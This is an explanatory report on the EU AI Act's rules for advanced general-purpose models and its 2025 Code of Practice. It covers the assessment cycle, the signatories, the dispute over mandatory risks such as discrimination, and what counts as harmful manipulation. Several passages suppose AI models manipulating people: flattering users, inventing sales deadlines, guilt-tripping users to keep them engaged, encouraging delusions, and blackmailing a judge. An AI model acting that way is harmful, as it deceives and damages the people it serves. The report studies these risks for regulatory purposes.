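# Harmful manipulation and societal risks in the EU's list of systemic AI risks

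## What the AI Act and its Code of Practice require of the most advanced models

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of the Act concerns AI systems with a particular use, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers the large models underneath many of those systems, and it puts the heaviest duties on the few companies that build the most advanced ones. These companies must look for "systemic risks" in their models and reduce them. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how. Under the code, developers must always assess four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation) and should also consider a looser group of risks to health, rights and society.

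### Which models the rules cover

A *general-purpose AI model* is one that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, unlike a program that only reads X-rays. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, relies mainly on the amount of computing used in training. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a repost of the Commission's 2025 announcement, gives the threshold as 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, or FLOP) for a model that can generate language.

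The Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. Such a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale, from the developer through the businesses that build on its model to the people who use their products. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion floating-point operations). A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

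The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is becoming outdated. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models above it, and all of them are now several generations old. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety rules raised the problem at the time, in a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition by a non-profit group that works on AI risk. They had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update it or find a better one. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act but did not change Article 51, which sets the threshold.

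Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. It does not specify which risks developers should look for, how thoroughly to look for them, or how much risk is too much.

### The Code and its signatories

Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill such gaps. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025, after nine months of work under independent chairs appointed by the Commission. Companies, civil society groups and outside experts commented on successive drafts. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every developer of general-purpose models. Only the Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" for short) concerns systemic risk.

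Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets Article 55 of the Act. The European Commission's official web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. A recital in the European Union's amending law states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and grant no "presumption of conformity". It is therefore no longer safe to assume that regulators will take adherence to the Code as compliance with the law, although CSET, among many others, described the benefit of signing in such strong terms in 2025. The amending law also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, which would have given it more formal weight. Developers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, as it has this one. Adherence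 is good evidence of compliance, but a Signatory could follow the Code and still face a challenge.

The Commission's page now lists 21 full signatories:

- the large American developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI;
- Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere and ServiceNow;
- AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER.

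xAI, the developer of Grok, signed the Safety and Security chapter alone, which makes it a Signatory for every purpose that matters to systemic risk. The list has shrunk. An earlier copy of the European Commission page had 28 names, and the eight that have since gone are little-known firms. Most of the remaining 21 probably have no model above 10^25 FLOP either, so the number of companies that the Code actually binds is well below the number that signed.

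Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected to "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. TechInformed reported in August 2025 that no Chinese company had signed, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are still not on the list of signatories. The Act still applies to them if they offer their models in the EU, wherever they are based.

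### The assessment cycle

The Code first requires each Signatory to write a Safety and Security Framework. Several companies already had a similar document, called a *developer framework*, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Signatories must give their Framework unredacted to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but they have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risk.

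The full cycle then has four steps, and a Signatory must complete it before it puts a model on the market.

To identify systemic risks, the Signatory takes the four specified risks as given. It also lists other risks that the model might pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and determines which are systemic. For each systemic risk, it writes *risk scenarios* that describe how the harm could come about, such as a campaign that uses the model to hold private conversations with thousands of undecided voters.

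To analyse each risk, signatories gather background evidence, test the model, work through the scenarios and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate". Much of the testing concerns the model's capabilities and propensities. A *capability* is something the model can do, such as writing a message that changes a reader's mind about a tax. A *propensity* is something it tends to do, such as flattering users or inventing deadlines as a sales assistant without being told to. A model may have a capability without the propensity to use it, and a test for one can miss the other. A *model evaluation* is a structured test of either, or of the model's effects on people. For example, researchers might ask volunteers for their opinion on a tax before and after a conversation with the model. The Code requires evaluations to be "at least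 state-of-the-art" and to include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

The Signatory must **decide whether the risks are acceptable** by comparing its findings with *risk tiers*, which are levels of capability or risk that it has set in advance. A hypothetical tier is "the model shifts opinions as much as a trained human canvasser does". Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached. If tiers do not suit a risk outside the four specified ones, the Signatory may use other criteria. The decision must include a safety margin for weak tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail.

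Each company draws these lines for itself. Signatories can update their Frameworks, as long as they log what changed and why, so the Code makes a late change visible to the AI Office but does not forbid it. CSET thought it critical that companies draw the lines beforehand, on the grounds that a company then cannot loosen its standards just as a release date approaches, but that claim is somewhat too strong.

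If a risk is unacceptable, the Signatory must address it before going ahead. It can hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, filter its inputs and outputs, train it to refuse certain requests, or open access in stages. It then repeats the assessment from the first step.

The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report, which the company must send to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must justify the decision to proceed, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and include all relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. A Signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The company does not have to wait for approval and can release the model the day it submits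 the report.

After release, signatories run lighter tests at set points, monitor how people use the model (*post-market monitoring*), and update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. They must also report serious incidents within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

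### Dates

Under Article 113 of the EU AI Act, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The article on fines and the Commission's other enforcement powers were delayed until the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that models released since 2 August 2025 have had to comply from the start, while companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line.

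The Commission could not enforce these obligations during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models itself, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission describes technical talks with companies as its "first tool of choice" and its formal powers as a fallback. Even so, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models, as the lawyer Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

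The 2026 amendments changed none of these dates. The "delay" to the AI Act reported in the press concerns high-risk systems, such as AI in hiring or in medical devices, whose rules now start in December 2027 or August 2028. Steptoe (2026), another law firm, confirms that the new law does not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models.

### What "regulators test for it" could mean

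The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that developers must now address, alongside weapons, hacking and loss of control. Inferring from this that European regulators test for threats that developers' own frameworks omit raises three separate questions.

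A company can leave manipulation out of its published framework and still test for it, or list it and test very little. Since August 2025, every Signatory with a covered model has had to assess manipulation, so the report that the AI Office receives may cover it even if the company's public framework does not.

In the cycle above, it is mostly the developer that tests for these risks, choosing the evaluations, setting the tiers and judging the result. The AI Office may run its own tests, but that does not mean it has done so. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others, who complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to check them.

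The tests may not be able to detect these threats. A hacking test often has a clear outcome because the attack works or fails, but it is much harder to establish, using a few hundred volunteers, whether a model could distort the beliefs of a population. The Code's "state-of-the-art" standard is of limited help because it ties the duty to existing methods. If the best available test for a risk is poor, a company can run it, meet the standard, and still not know whether its model is dangerous.

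## Which risks developers must always assess and which they need only consider

The Code lists four systemic risks that developers must always assess. To identify any others, developers collect possible risks, check them against a set of criteria and keep the ones they judge to be systemic.

### The two levels

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted under chairs Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists four *specified systemic risks* in Appendix 1.4. They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Every Signatory must treat all four as systemic risks of every model that the Code covers. The Code defines each risk in a few lines, and its definition of harmful manipulation centres on distorting what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do.

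Appendix 1.1 is much broader. It takes five types of risk from the AI Act, covering threats to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society in general. A few of its examples are what any safety regulator would look for, such as major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure. Most of the others are what this report calls *broad societal risks*. They include risks to public mental health, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security and democratic processes. The examples also include the concentration of power and illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

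Developers do have to consider these examples. Under the Code, Signatories "will draw upon" them when they compile their own list of possible risks. They must also take into account general research, what they know about their own and similar models (including serious incidents and monitoring after release), and anything relevant that the AI Office or its Scientific Panel of independent experts has told them. The AI Office therefore has some influence. If it circulated evidence that models give biased hiring advice, Signatories would have to weigh it, although each company would still draw its own conclusion.

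### What being on the list changes

Measure 2.1 of the Code, on identifying risks, automatically puts the specified risks on every Signatory's list. Even a company whose model is poor at chemistry must take the risk of chemical weapons through the whole assessment cycle. It may well conclude that the risk is tiny, but only at the end of the analysis.

A broad societal risk gets the same treatment only if the company identifies it as systemic. If the company considers the risk and drops it, the Code requires no scenario, no evaluation and no decision on whether it is acceptable. The Code requires outside testers only for the systemic risks that a company has identified, so they don't have to look for risks it wrongly left out. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected to the same weakness in an earlier draft in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses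 the Mark* (2025).

Measure 4.1 adds a second difference. It requires measurable risk tiers for specified risks, but lets a company use other "appropriate" criteria for any other systemic risk that tiers don't suit. This exception is sensible for a risk like discrimination, which is a tendency of the model and hard to describe as levels of increasing ability. A company could instead promise, for example, that the model will rank matched CVs equally whatever the applicant's name. But the exception also weakens the requirement, since the alternative criteria don't have to be measurable. Companies also don't have to estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far, because that requirement applies only to risks with tiers.

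Harmful manipulation does not qualify for the exception, so a Signatory must find a measurable scale for it, even though persuasion may be as hard to measure as bias.

The requirement to always assess certain risks also has limits. The Code lets a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if the company foresees no materially different scenario, the model scores no higher on quick benchmarks than a model whose risks were already acceptable, and there is no other reason for concern. The company then doesn't need to bring in outside evaluators for that risk. Companies may also reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Every covered model therefore needs a conclusion on manipulation, but some conclusions will rest mostly on tests of an older model.

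Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report that goes to the AI Office must describe how the company identified risks of the five types in Appendix 1.1. The measure does not expressly require a reason for each discarded risk, so a general account of the process might be enough.

### The filter

Appendix 1.2 gives the criteria for keeping or dropping a risk. Three of them, the *essential characteristics*, repeat the Act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, its impact on the EU market is significant, and that impact can spread at scale along the value chain.

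Six more are *contributing characteristics*. The risk may increase with a model's capabilities or emerge at the frontier, and it may increase with the model's reach. It may materialise faster than anyone can respond, set off other risks, or cause changes that are very hard to reverse. A small number of people or events may be enough to cause disproportionate harm.

The Code has no scoring rule. The natural reading is that a risk needs all three essential characteristics and that the contributing ones help with borderline cases, but the appendix doesn't say so explicitly. If in doubt, Signatories should interpret it in good faith, considering the Act's definition and how probable and severe the harm is.

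The main difficulty is that neither the Act nor the Code defines "specific to". On a narrow reading, a risk is specific to frontier capabilities only if weaker models do not pose it. On a wider reading, a risk also qualifies if frontier capabilities make it materially worse. The contributing characteristics slightly favour the wider reading, because they allow for risks that increase with capabilities as well as risks that emerge at the frontier.

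**Mass political persuasion.** Suppose a campaign contractor connects a frontier model to thousands of messaging accounts, and the model holds private, personalised conversations with two million voters in the month before an election. If this amounts to strategic distortion, it counts as harmful manipulation, which developers must assess without first applying the filter. Applying the filter anyway shows how much difference it makes for a risk to be specified.

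The risk of a distorted election is a risk to society because it threatens democratic processes, and it also affects fundamental rights. Its impact is large, and it counts as an "impact on the Union market" because the Act's definition includes negative effects on society as a whole. The impact can also spread at scale, because one model can serve many campaigns through many products. Most of the contributing characteristics are present: the harm grows with reach, happens within weeks, takes only a small team to cause, and is very hard to undo once the winner has taken office.

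The only criterion in doubt is whether the risk is specific to frontier capabilities. Older models can write leaflets and fake comments, but they are worse at keeping up a long conversation, remembering what a particular voter cares about and adjusting the argument to fit. If those skills make a model more persuasive, the risk meets the criterion. If a weak model with the same number of accounts would change about as many votes, a company could argue that it does not. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, made nearly this argument in March 2025, when it wrote in *EU AI Act* (2025) that there was no convincing evidence that state-of-the-art performance played a major role in problems such as misinformation on platforms. Specified status requires developers to investigate the risk, when they could otherwise have used that uncertainty to drop it.

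**Discriminatory hiring advice.** Suppose that employers ask a model to rank job applicants, that it places people with Turkish names below equally qualified people with German names, and that older and smaller models do the same. The company has to consider this risk because Appendix 1.1 lists non-discrimination among its examples and Appendix 1.3 lists "discriminatory bias" among the sources of risk.

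This example easily passes two of the essential tests. Biased ranking by a widely used model would affect many people in the labour market, and the impact would spread down the value chain because every recruitment product built on the model could inherit the bias. The example has fewer of the contributing characteristics. The harm grows with the model's reach and is hard to put right because applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, but it isn't especially sudden and doesn't depend on a few malicious people.

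On the narrow reading, the risk fails the specificity test because a much weaker model gives the same bad advice, so the company can drop it no matter how many applicants lose out. On the wider reading, the risk might qualify if there is evidence that bias grows as models improve, or that employers let a frontier model interview and reject candidates by itself when they wouldn't have trusted an older one to do so. If the model could infer from an applicant's writing that she was pregnant, and weaker models couldn't, the resulting discrimination would be specific to its capabilities on either reading.

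### How the list changed from draft to draft

The Code went through three public drafts. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), from November of that year, had six mandatory risks: cyber offence, CBRN risks, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, "persuasion and manipulation", and large-scale discrimination. Under the draft, signatories "may" identify others, such as large-scale privacy infringements. The draft listed these risks before there were criteria to justify the list, and the chairs asked readers, as an open question, what criteria should define a systemic risk.

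According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the second draft came out on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* folded automated AI research into a new entry called "loss of human oversight", which left five mandatory risks, including discrimination. The discrimination entry described almost exactly the hiring example, with models widely used in high-stakes automated decisions and biased patterns passing from one model into many products.

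The second draft, in December 2024, also introduced the criteria, which the chairs wrote they had used to choose their five risks. One was specificity to high-impact capabilities. Others, such as speed and irreversibility, later became contributing characteristics. Some were practical: whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a model developer could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how. The chairs included discrimination even though specificity to high-impact capabilities was already a criterion. Specificity was then one of about ten considerations, and by March it had become a condition.

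The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) committed Signatories to "selecting" the systemic risks significant enough to warrant further work. It made four risks mandatory and moved discrimination to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration". The final text of July 2025 kept the four, renamed them "specified" risks, and rewrote the rest.

| Version | Manipulation | Discrimination | Loss of control |
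|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Mandatory, as "persuasion and manipulation"; covers disinformation by name | Mandatory, as "large-scale discrimination" | Mandatory; automated AI research is a separate risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Mandatory; renamed "large-scale, harmful manipulation" | Mandatory; renamed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" | Mandatory; renamed "loss of human oversight" and now covers automated AI research |
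| Third draft, March 2025 | Mandatory, as "harmful manipulation" | Optional | Mandatory, as "loss of control" again |
| Final text, July 2025 | Mandatory | Developers must consider it, and must assess it only if they judge it systemic | Mandatory |

Some published accounts of this history are wrong. Large-scale discrimination was among the second draft's five mandatory risks and became optional only in the third draft. But Torchio and Goodgeri (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, report that critics faulted the second draft for making it optional. They also write that the final version doesn't distinguish between systemic risks, but while that version dropped the word "optional", it still gives the four specified risks a different status from all others.

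Manipulation stayed on the mandatory list throughout, but its scope narrowed. The first draft's entry covered disinformation and misinformation, loss of trust in the media, and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". The second draft limited it to large-scale manipulation "specific to high-impact capabilities", with election interference as an example.

### The case for a narrow list

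The 2025 paper *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, on platform regulation, describes the negotiations as a contest between two ideas of systemic risk. One focuses on extreme societal or existential dangers, the traditional concern of AI safety. The other gives equal weight to harms such as violations of fundamental rights.

The legal argument for the narrow list, as its critics reconstructed it, has four premises:

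1. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to assess systemic risks, and Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
2. High-impact capabilities are those at or beyond the level of the most advanced models.
3. A risk that weaker models pose as well is not specific to such capabilities.
4. Weaker models already discriminate, leak personal data and produce abusive images.

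It follows that these harms, however serious, are not systemic risks, and that the Code shouldn't make every developer assess them. The drafters of the third version, quoted by CDT, added that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets deal with such harms better. The critics also report two further defences, that rights risks arise more clearly in finished products than in the underlying model, and that a list close to companies' existing safety frameworks would make compliance easy.

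### The critics' answers

Eight of the Act's negotiators disputed the first premise: six current or former shadow rapporteurs of the European Parliament (members who follow a law for their political groups), its rapporteur Brando Benifei, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the EU's member states under the Spanish presidency. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president for technology, they argued that the draft confused which models fall under the strict rules with which risks developers must assess. In their view, capabilities determine which models are covered, and the developer of a covered model must assess every systemic risk it poses, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy, with no "further narrowing on severity or significance".

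The text of the Act doesn't support this distinction well, though it is a reasonable one to want. The specificity requirement is in the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) and is also connected to the classification of models in Article 51. The negotiators quoted from that definition several times but left out its opening words, which their opponents relied on. Their testimony about what they had intended carries some political weight, but it can't remove a phrase that the legislators adopted.

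Recital 110 is a better argument. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, and this one's examples of systemic risk include negative effects on democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". It later mentions "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies", disinformation and harm to privacy. CDT notes that the Act presents this second group as risks that international approaches had identified. Legislators evidently thought that bias and disinformation could be systemic risks.

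In EU law, a recital helps to interpret an article but can't override it, so recital 110 does not abolish the specificity test. It is, however, strong evidence against the narrow reading of that test. If a risk stopped being systemic as soon as weaker models posed it too, discriminatory content would almost never qualify, and the legislators would have chosen an example that their own definition excludes. A better interpretation is that discrimination is a systemic risk in some cases but not others. That would justify requiring developers to investigate the question for each model, but would not by itself justify treating discrimination the same way as biological weapons. The chairs cite the same recital to support the four specified risks, because the international approaches it mentions also cover weapons, hacking and control.

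CDT disputed the third premise by pointing to reach. The Act treats systemic risk as increasing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and the most capable models tend to be used in the most products. The same bias does more damage in a model that thousands of businesses use than in one that hardly anyone uses. This is plainly true of the harm, but it is less clear that it makes the harm "specific to" high-impact capabilities, since a cheap, mediocre model can also become very popular.

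CDT disputed the fourth premise by citing research on prejudice against African American English, which found that larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers in some respects. If that pattern is general, some discrimination gets worse as models advance, and the wider reading of "specific to" would cover it. One finding about one dialect in models from before 2025 can't establish that this happens in hiring or in today's models. But it does show that the premise is a factual claim that needs testing, and the third draft gave companies little reason to test it.

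CDT's most detailed argument is that other laws leave gaps. The rest of the AI Act mostly regulates finished systems, and a product built on a frontier model may fall outside the high-risk categories. Even for high-risk systems, only public bodies and some private organisations must assess the impact on fundamental rights. The maker of a high-risk system must manage only those risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or through technical information, which excludes bias that comes from the underlying model. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act does not require an assessment of fundamental rights. Data protection authorities decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.

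The gap in the hiring example has widened since CDT wrote, because the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment tools to December 2027 at the earliest. Ordinary equality law still applies to an employer who discriminates, but a rejected applicant would have to suspect the bias and prove it without access to the model.

A coalition including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the 5Rights Foundation answered the two remaining defences in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a second open letter to Virkkunen. The signatories responded to the claim that rights risks belong to finished products by arguing that these risks also come from how developers pre-train and fine-tune a model, and that the Act makes developers responsible for systemic risks whatever duties fall on others. On compliance, they objected that only one of the company frameworks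 cited by the drafters had any meaningful provisions on human rights or child abuse material. The second draft's criterion of "established practice" suggests that the drafters chose risks at least partly because companies already covered them. If so, the list would be poorly suited to finding threats that companies overlook.

### The opposite complaint

Hugging Face thought that the March draft made too many risks mandatory. Of the four, it regarded cyber offence as "by far the most concrete", one that developers could measure and reduce with specific scenarios in mind. It complained that the draft left each developer to define both "harmful" and "manipulation", even though a developer's commercial interests might conflict with public health. Judging the models of early 2025, it thought loss of control, as the draft defined it, was closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. On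 biological weapons, it quoted a study that found no immediate risk from the language models of the time. It suggested moving every risk except cyber offence to the optional list, at least until the next review. It argued that large companies had the resources to produce results loosely related to such vague categories, but that small open developers who depended on an established scientific method did not.

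Hugging Face had a commercial interest in light rules for open models, but its objection points to an inconsistency in the list. The drafters excluded discrimination because they doubted that it was specific to frontier capabilities, yet they included manipulation, for which the evidence of specificity was also disputed. The best justification for this difference is probably expected severity. A model that could reliably distort the beliefs of a population would be far more dangerous than today's chatbots, and the Code endorses precaution where scientific data are lacking. But under the Code's version of that principle, companies should also extrapolate adoption rates when they identify risks. Adoption makes biased hiring advice dangerous, so precaution supports watching discrimination closely too.

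### Was it "entirely voluntary"?

The negotiators mainly complained that assessing and mitigating risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", which was close to true for discrimination. The *Fortune* article *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) quotes the official summary of the third draft, which calls the moved items "additional risks that providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". CDT found that the draft still imposed a weak duty. Developers were to consider these risks where they were reasonably foreseeable, and to select them for assessment only if they were specific to high-impact capabilities, so a company had to consider discrimination but did not have to assess it.

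The complaint was overstated with regard to democracy. Harmful manipulation remained mandatory to assess, and the second draft had already used election interference as its example of such manipulation, yet the negotiators' letter lists "foreign interference or election manipulation" among the things that could now go wrong. Other risks to democracy did become optional. For example, a chatbot that gives millions of people the wrong polling date by mistake may seriously harm an election, but it would be difficult to call that manipulation because nobody intends to distort anything.

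The civil society letter describes privacy, child abuse material and non-consensual images as subject to the same downgrade, but none of them had been mandatory in any draft. The first draft included a question about how to handle abusive images, and the second put them among the risks that Signatories "commit to considering". In March the commitment weakened to "potential consideration", which is a loss, but a smaller one than for discrimination.

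DutchNews' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025), citing the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, went further and reported that AI companies would "no longer have to test" their systems for discriminatory or racist content. Companies had never had to, because the Act's obligations for these models were still more than four months away and the change was from one draft to the next. The same article quotes the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak, who signed the letter, objecting to "a complex maze of additional narrowing criteria". That objection has held up better, since the criteria remained in the final text.

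### What the final text conceded

Benifei told *Fortune* that he had met the AI Office's experts and expected improvements. Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs and a former MEP, welcomed the letter's suggestions on wording. The final Code moved towards the critics' position and dropped the appendix of optional risks. It now names non-discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and abusive images as examples that Signatories "will draw upon", and companies have to report to the AI Office on how they did so. Torchio and Goodgeri welcome the duty to analyse other risks systematically, and think it especially relevant to mental health, after reports of flattering chatbots that encouraged delusions and self-harm.

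The critics lost the central dispute. Discrimination did not return to the mandatory list, and specificity to high-impact capabilities became the first of the three essential characteristics. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* observes that the four specified risks barely mention fundamental rights outside the entry on manipulation. That entry refers to fundamental rights and "exploitation based on protected characteristics", such as a campaign that targets people because of their religion, but none of the four risks covers unintentional bias.

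The Act's rules on incidents fit awkwardly with this result. Developers must report serious breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, so a company could have to report a type of incident that it had dropped from its assessment before release. It must then consider that incident when it next compiles its list of risks. Discrimination could enter the assessment this way, after the harm has happened.

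According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, Benifei and his fellow MEP Michael McNamara welcomed the final text as a compromise and a "first level of protection", but worried about how it would work in practice. Torchio and Goodgeri want the next review of the Code, due by 2027, to add discrimination to the appendix as a separate risk. For now, each developer decides whether biased hiring advice is a systemic risk of its model, and the AI Office can challenge that decision only if the Model Report includes enough of the developer's reasoning.

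## What counts as harmful manipulation

The Code's three-sentence entry on harmful manipulation, in Appendix 1.4, describes the risk of "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The target must be a large population or a high-stakes decision-maker, and the means are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. Samwald and colleagues are particularly concerned about long conversations and about influence that people don't know of or can't reasonably detect. They warn that manipulative capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

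Developers must apply this short description to every covered model, but almost every element of it is ambiguous. The December 2024 draft, quoted in MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, was vaguer. It described the risk as the "facilitation of large-scale manipulation" without explaining what manipulation meant. MediaLaws objected that each provider would have wide discretion to decide when influence on an election counted as manipulation. Its example was Romania, which annulled an election over accusations that pro-Russian campaigns had used TikTok, and then faced a backlash. The final text at least describes what manipulation does to people and, unlike the quoted draft, mentions decision-makers.

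### The wording, element by element

The Code's entry on harmful manipulation is best read as covering both a propagandist with a capable model and a model that manipulates on its own. Appendix 1.3 lists two relevant sources of systemic risk: the capability to manipulate, and a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, with manipulation as an example. Under one of the recitals, signatories are also to interpret the Code in the light of its purpose. The word "enabling" leaves room for a narrower reading. In the entries on weapons and cyber offence it mainly means helping a malicious person, but the entry on manipulation uses the word without mentioning such a person. A strict reader could therefore argue that a model which manipulates people unprompted "enables" nobody and falls outside the definition.

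A harder problem is that the entry doesn't specify what to compare the model with. The risk includes "significantly enhancing" the ability to persuade, deceive and target people, but a campaign can already hire canvassers, buy advertisements or use last year's model. A company will find a large enhancement if it compares its new model with a leaflet, but may find none if it compares it with a skilled canvasser. If it compares each new model only with its previous one, each enhancement may look small while the total grows.

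"Strategic distortion" is the most important phrase and the least clear, and the Code's glossary does not define it. "Distortion" implies an undistorted state, presumably what people would believe or do if they could weigh the relevant facts properly, so changing someone's mind is not enough. "Strategic" implies that the influence serves a goal. The word clearly applies if a party official sets the goal. It applies less clearly when nobody planned the influence, for example when a company trains a model to keep users talking and the model learns to do this by making them feel guilty.

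Klenk (2022) argued that online manipulation is, as his article's title puts it, "sometimes hidden, always careless". A careless influencer uses whatever works and doesn't mind whether it gives people good reasons. That is a fair description of a model that a company has optimised for engagement. On this approach, influence is strategic if it occurs because it serves a goal, whether a person chose that goal or training instilled it. Mistakes do not count as strategic. The stricter reading, which requires a human to have planned the distortion, would exclude some of the cases most specific to AI.

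This part of the definition includes effects on either behaviour or beliefs, so a campaign that convinces millions of people that officials falsified a vote count meets it even if none of them acts on that belief. It does not include feelings, so a model that makes people angrier or lonelier meets it only if their beliefs or behaviour change as a result.

The entry gives no number for a "large" population. Private conversations with two million voters must surely count, even though each has an audience of one, because the emphasis on multi-turn interactions would otherwise make little sense. It is less clear whether a campaign against the 5,000 members of a religious minority in one city counts. The entry's reference to protected characteristics suggests concern for such groups, but 5,000 people are not obviously a large population. A fraudster who uses a model to defraud one person is outside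 the definition unless he runs the same scheme on thousands of others.

The entry also does not list any high-stakes decision-makers. Ministers, judges, central bankers and generals are the natural candidates. The head of a large bank or the engineer in charge of a power grid would probably qualify too, since their decisions can also affect many people.

The three means do little to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence. Deception is usually wrong, but persuasion is a normal part of politics, and personalised targeting is only a way of delivering a message, honest or not, so the distinction depends almost entirely on "strategic distortion". The list of means does limit what the entry covers, though. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, treats persuasion as any influence meant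 to change beliefs or behaviour, which is broad enough to include guilt and fear. It distinguishes persuasion from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options. A model that blackmails a judge may therefore fall outside the entry on manipulation, although it would be at least as alarming.

### The ban in Article 5

The AI Act also deals with manipulation in Article 5, a list of AI practices that the EU forbids outright. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

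1. Someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques (such as images that flash by too fast to notice), or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to decide in an informed way, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
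4. That behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban and the Code overlap in subject but differ in almost everything else.

| | Article 5(1)(a) | Harmful manipulation in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Object | AI systems and their uses | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Duty | Refrain from the practice | Assess the risk and keep it acceptable |
| Scale | One victim is enough | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
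| What changes | Behaviour | Behaviour or beliefs |
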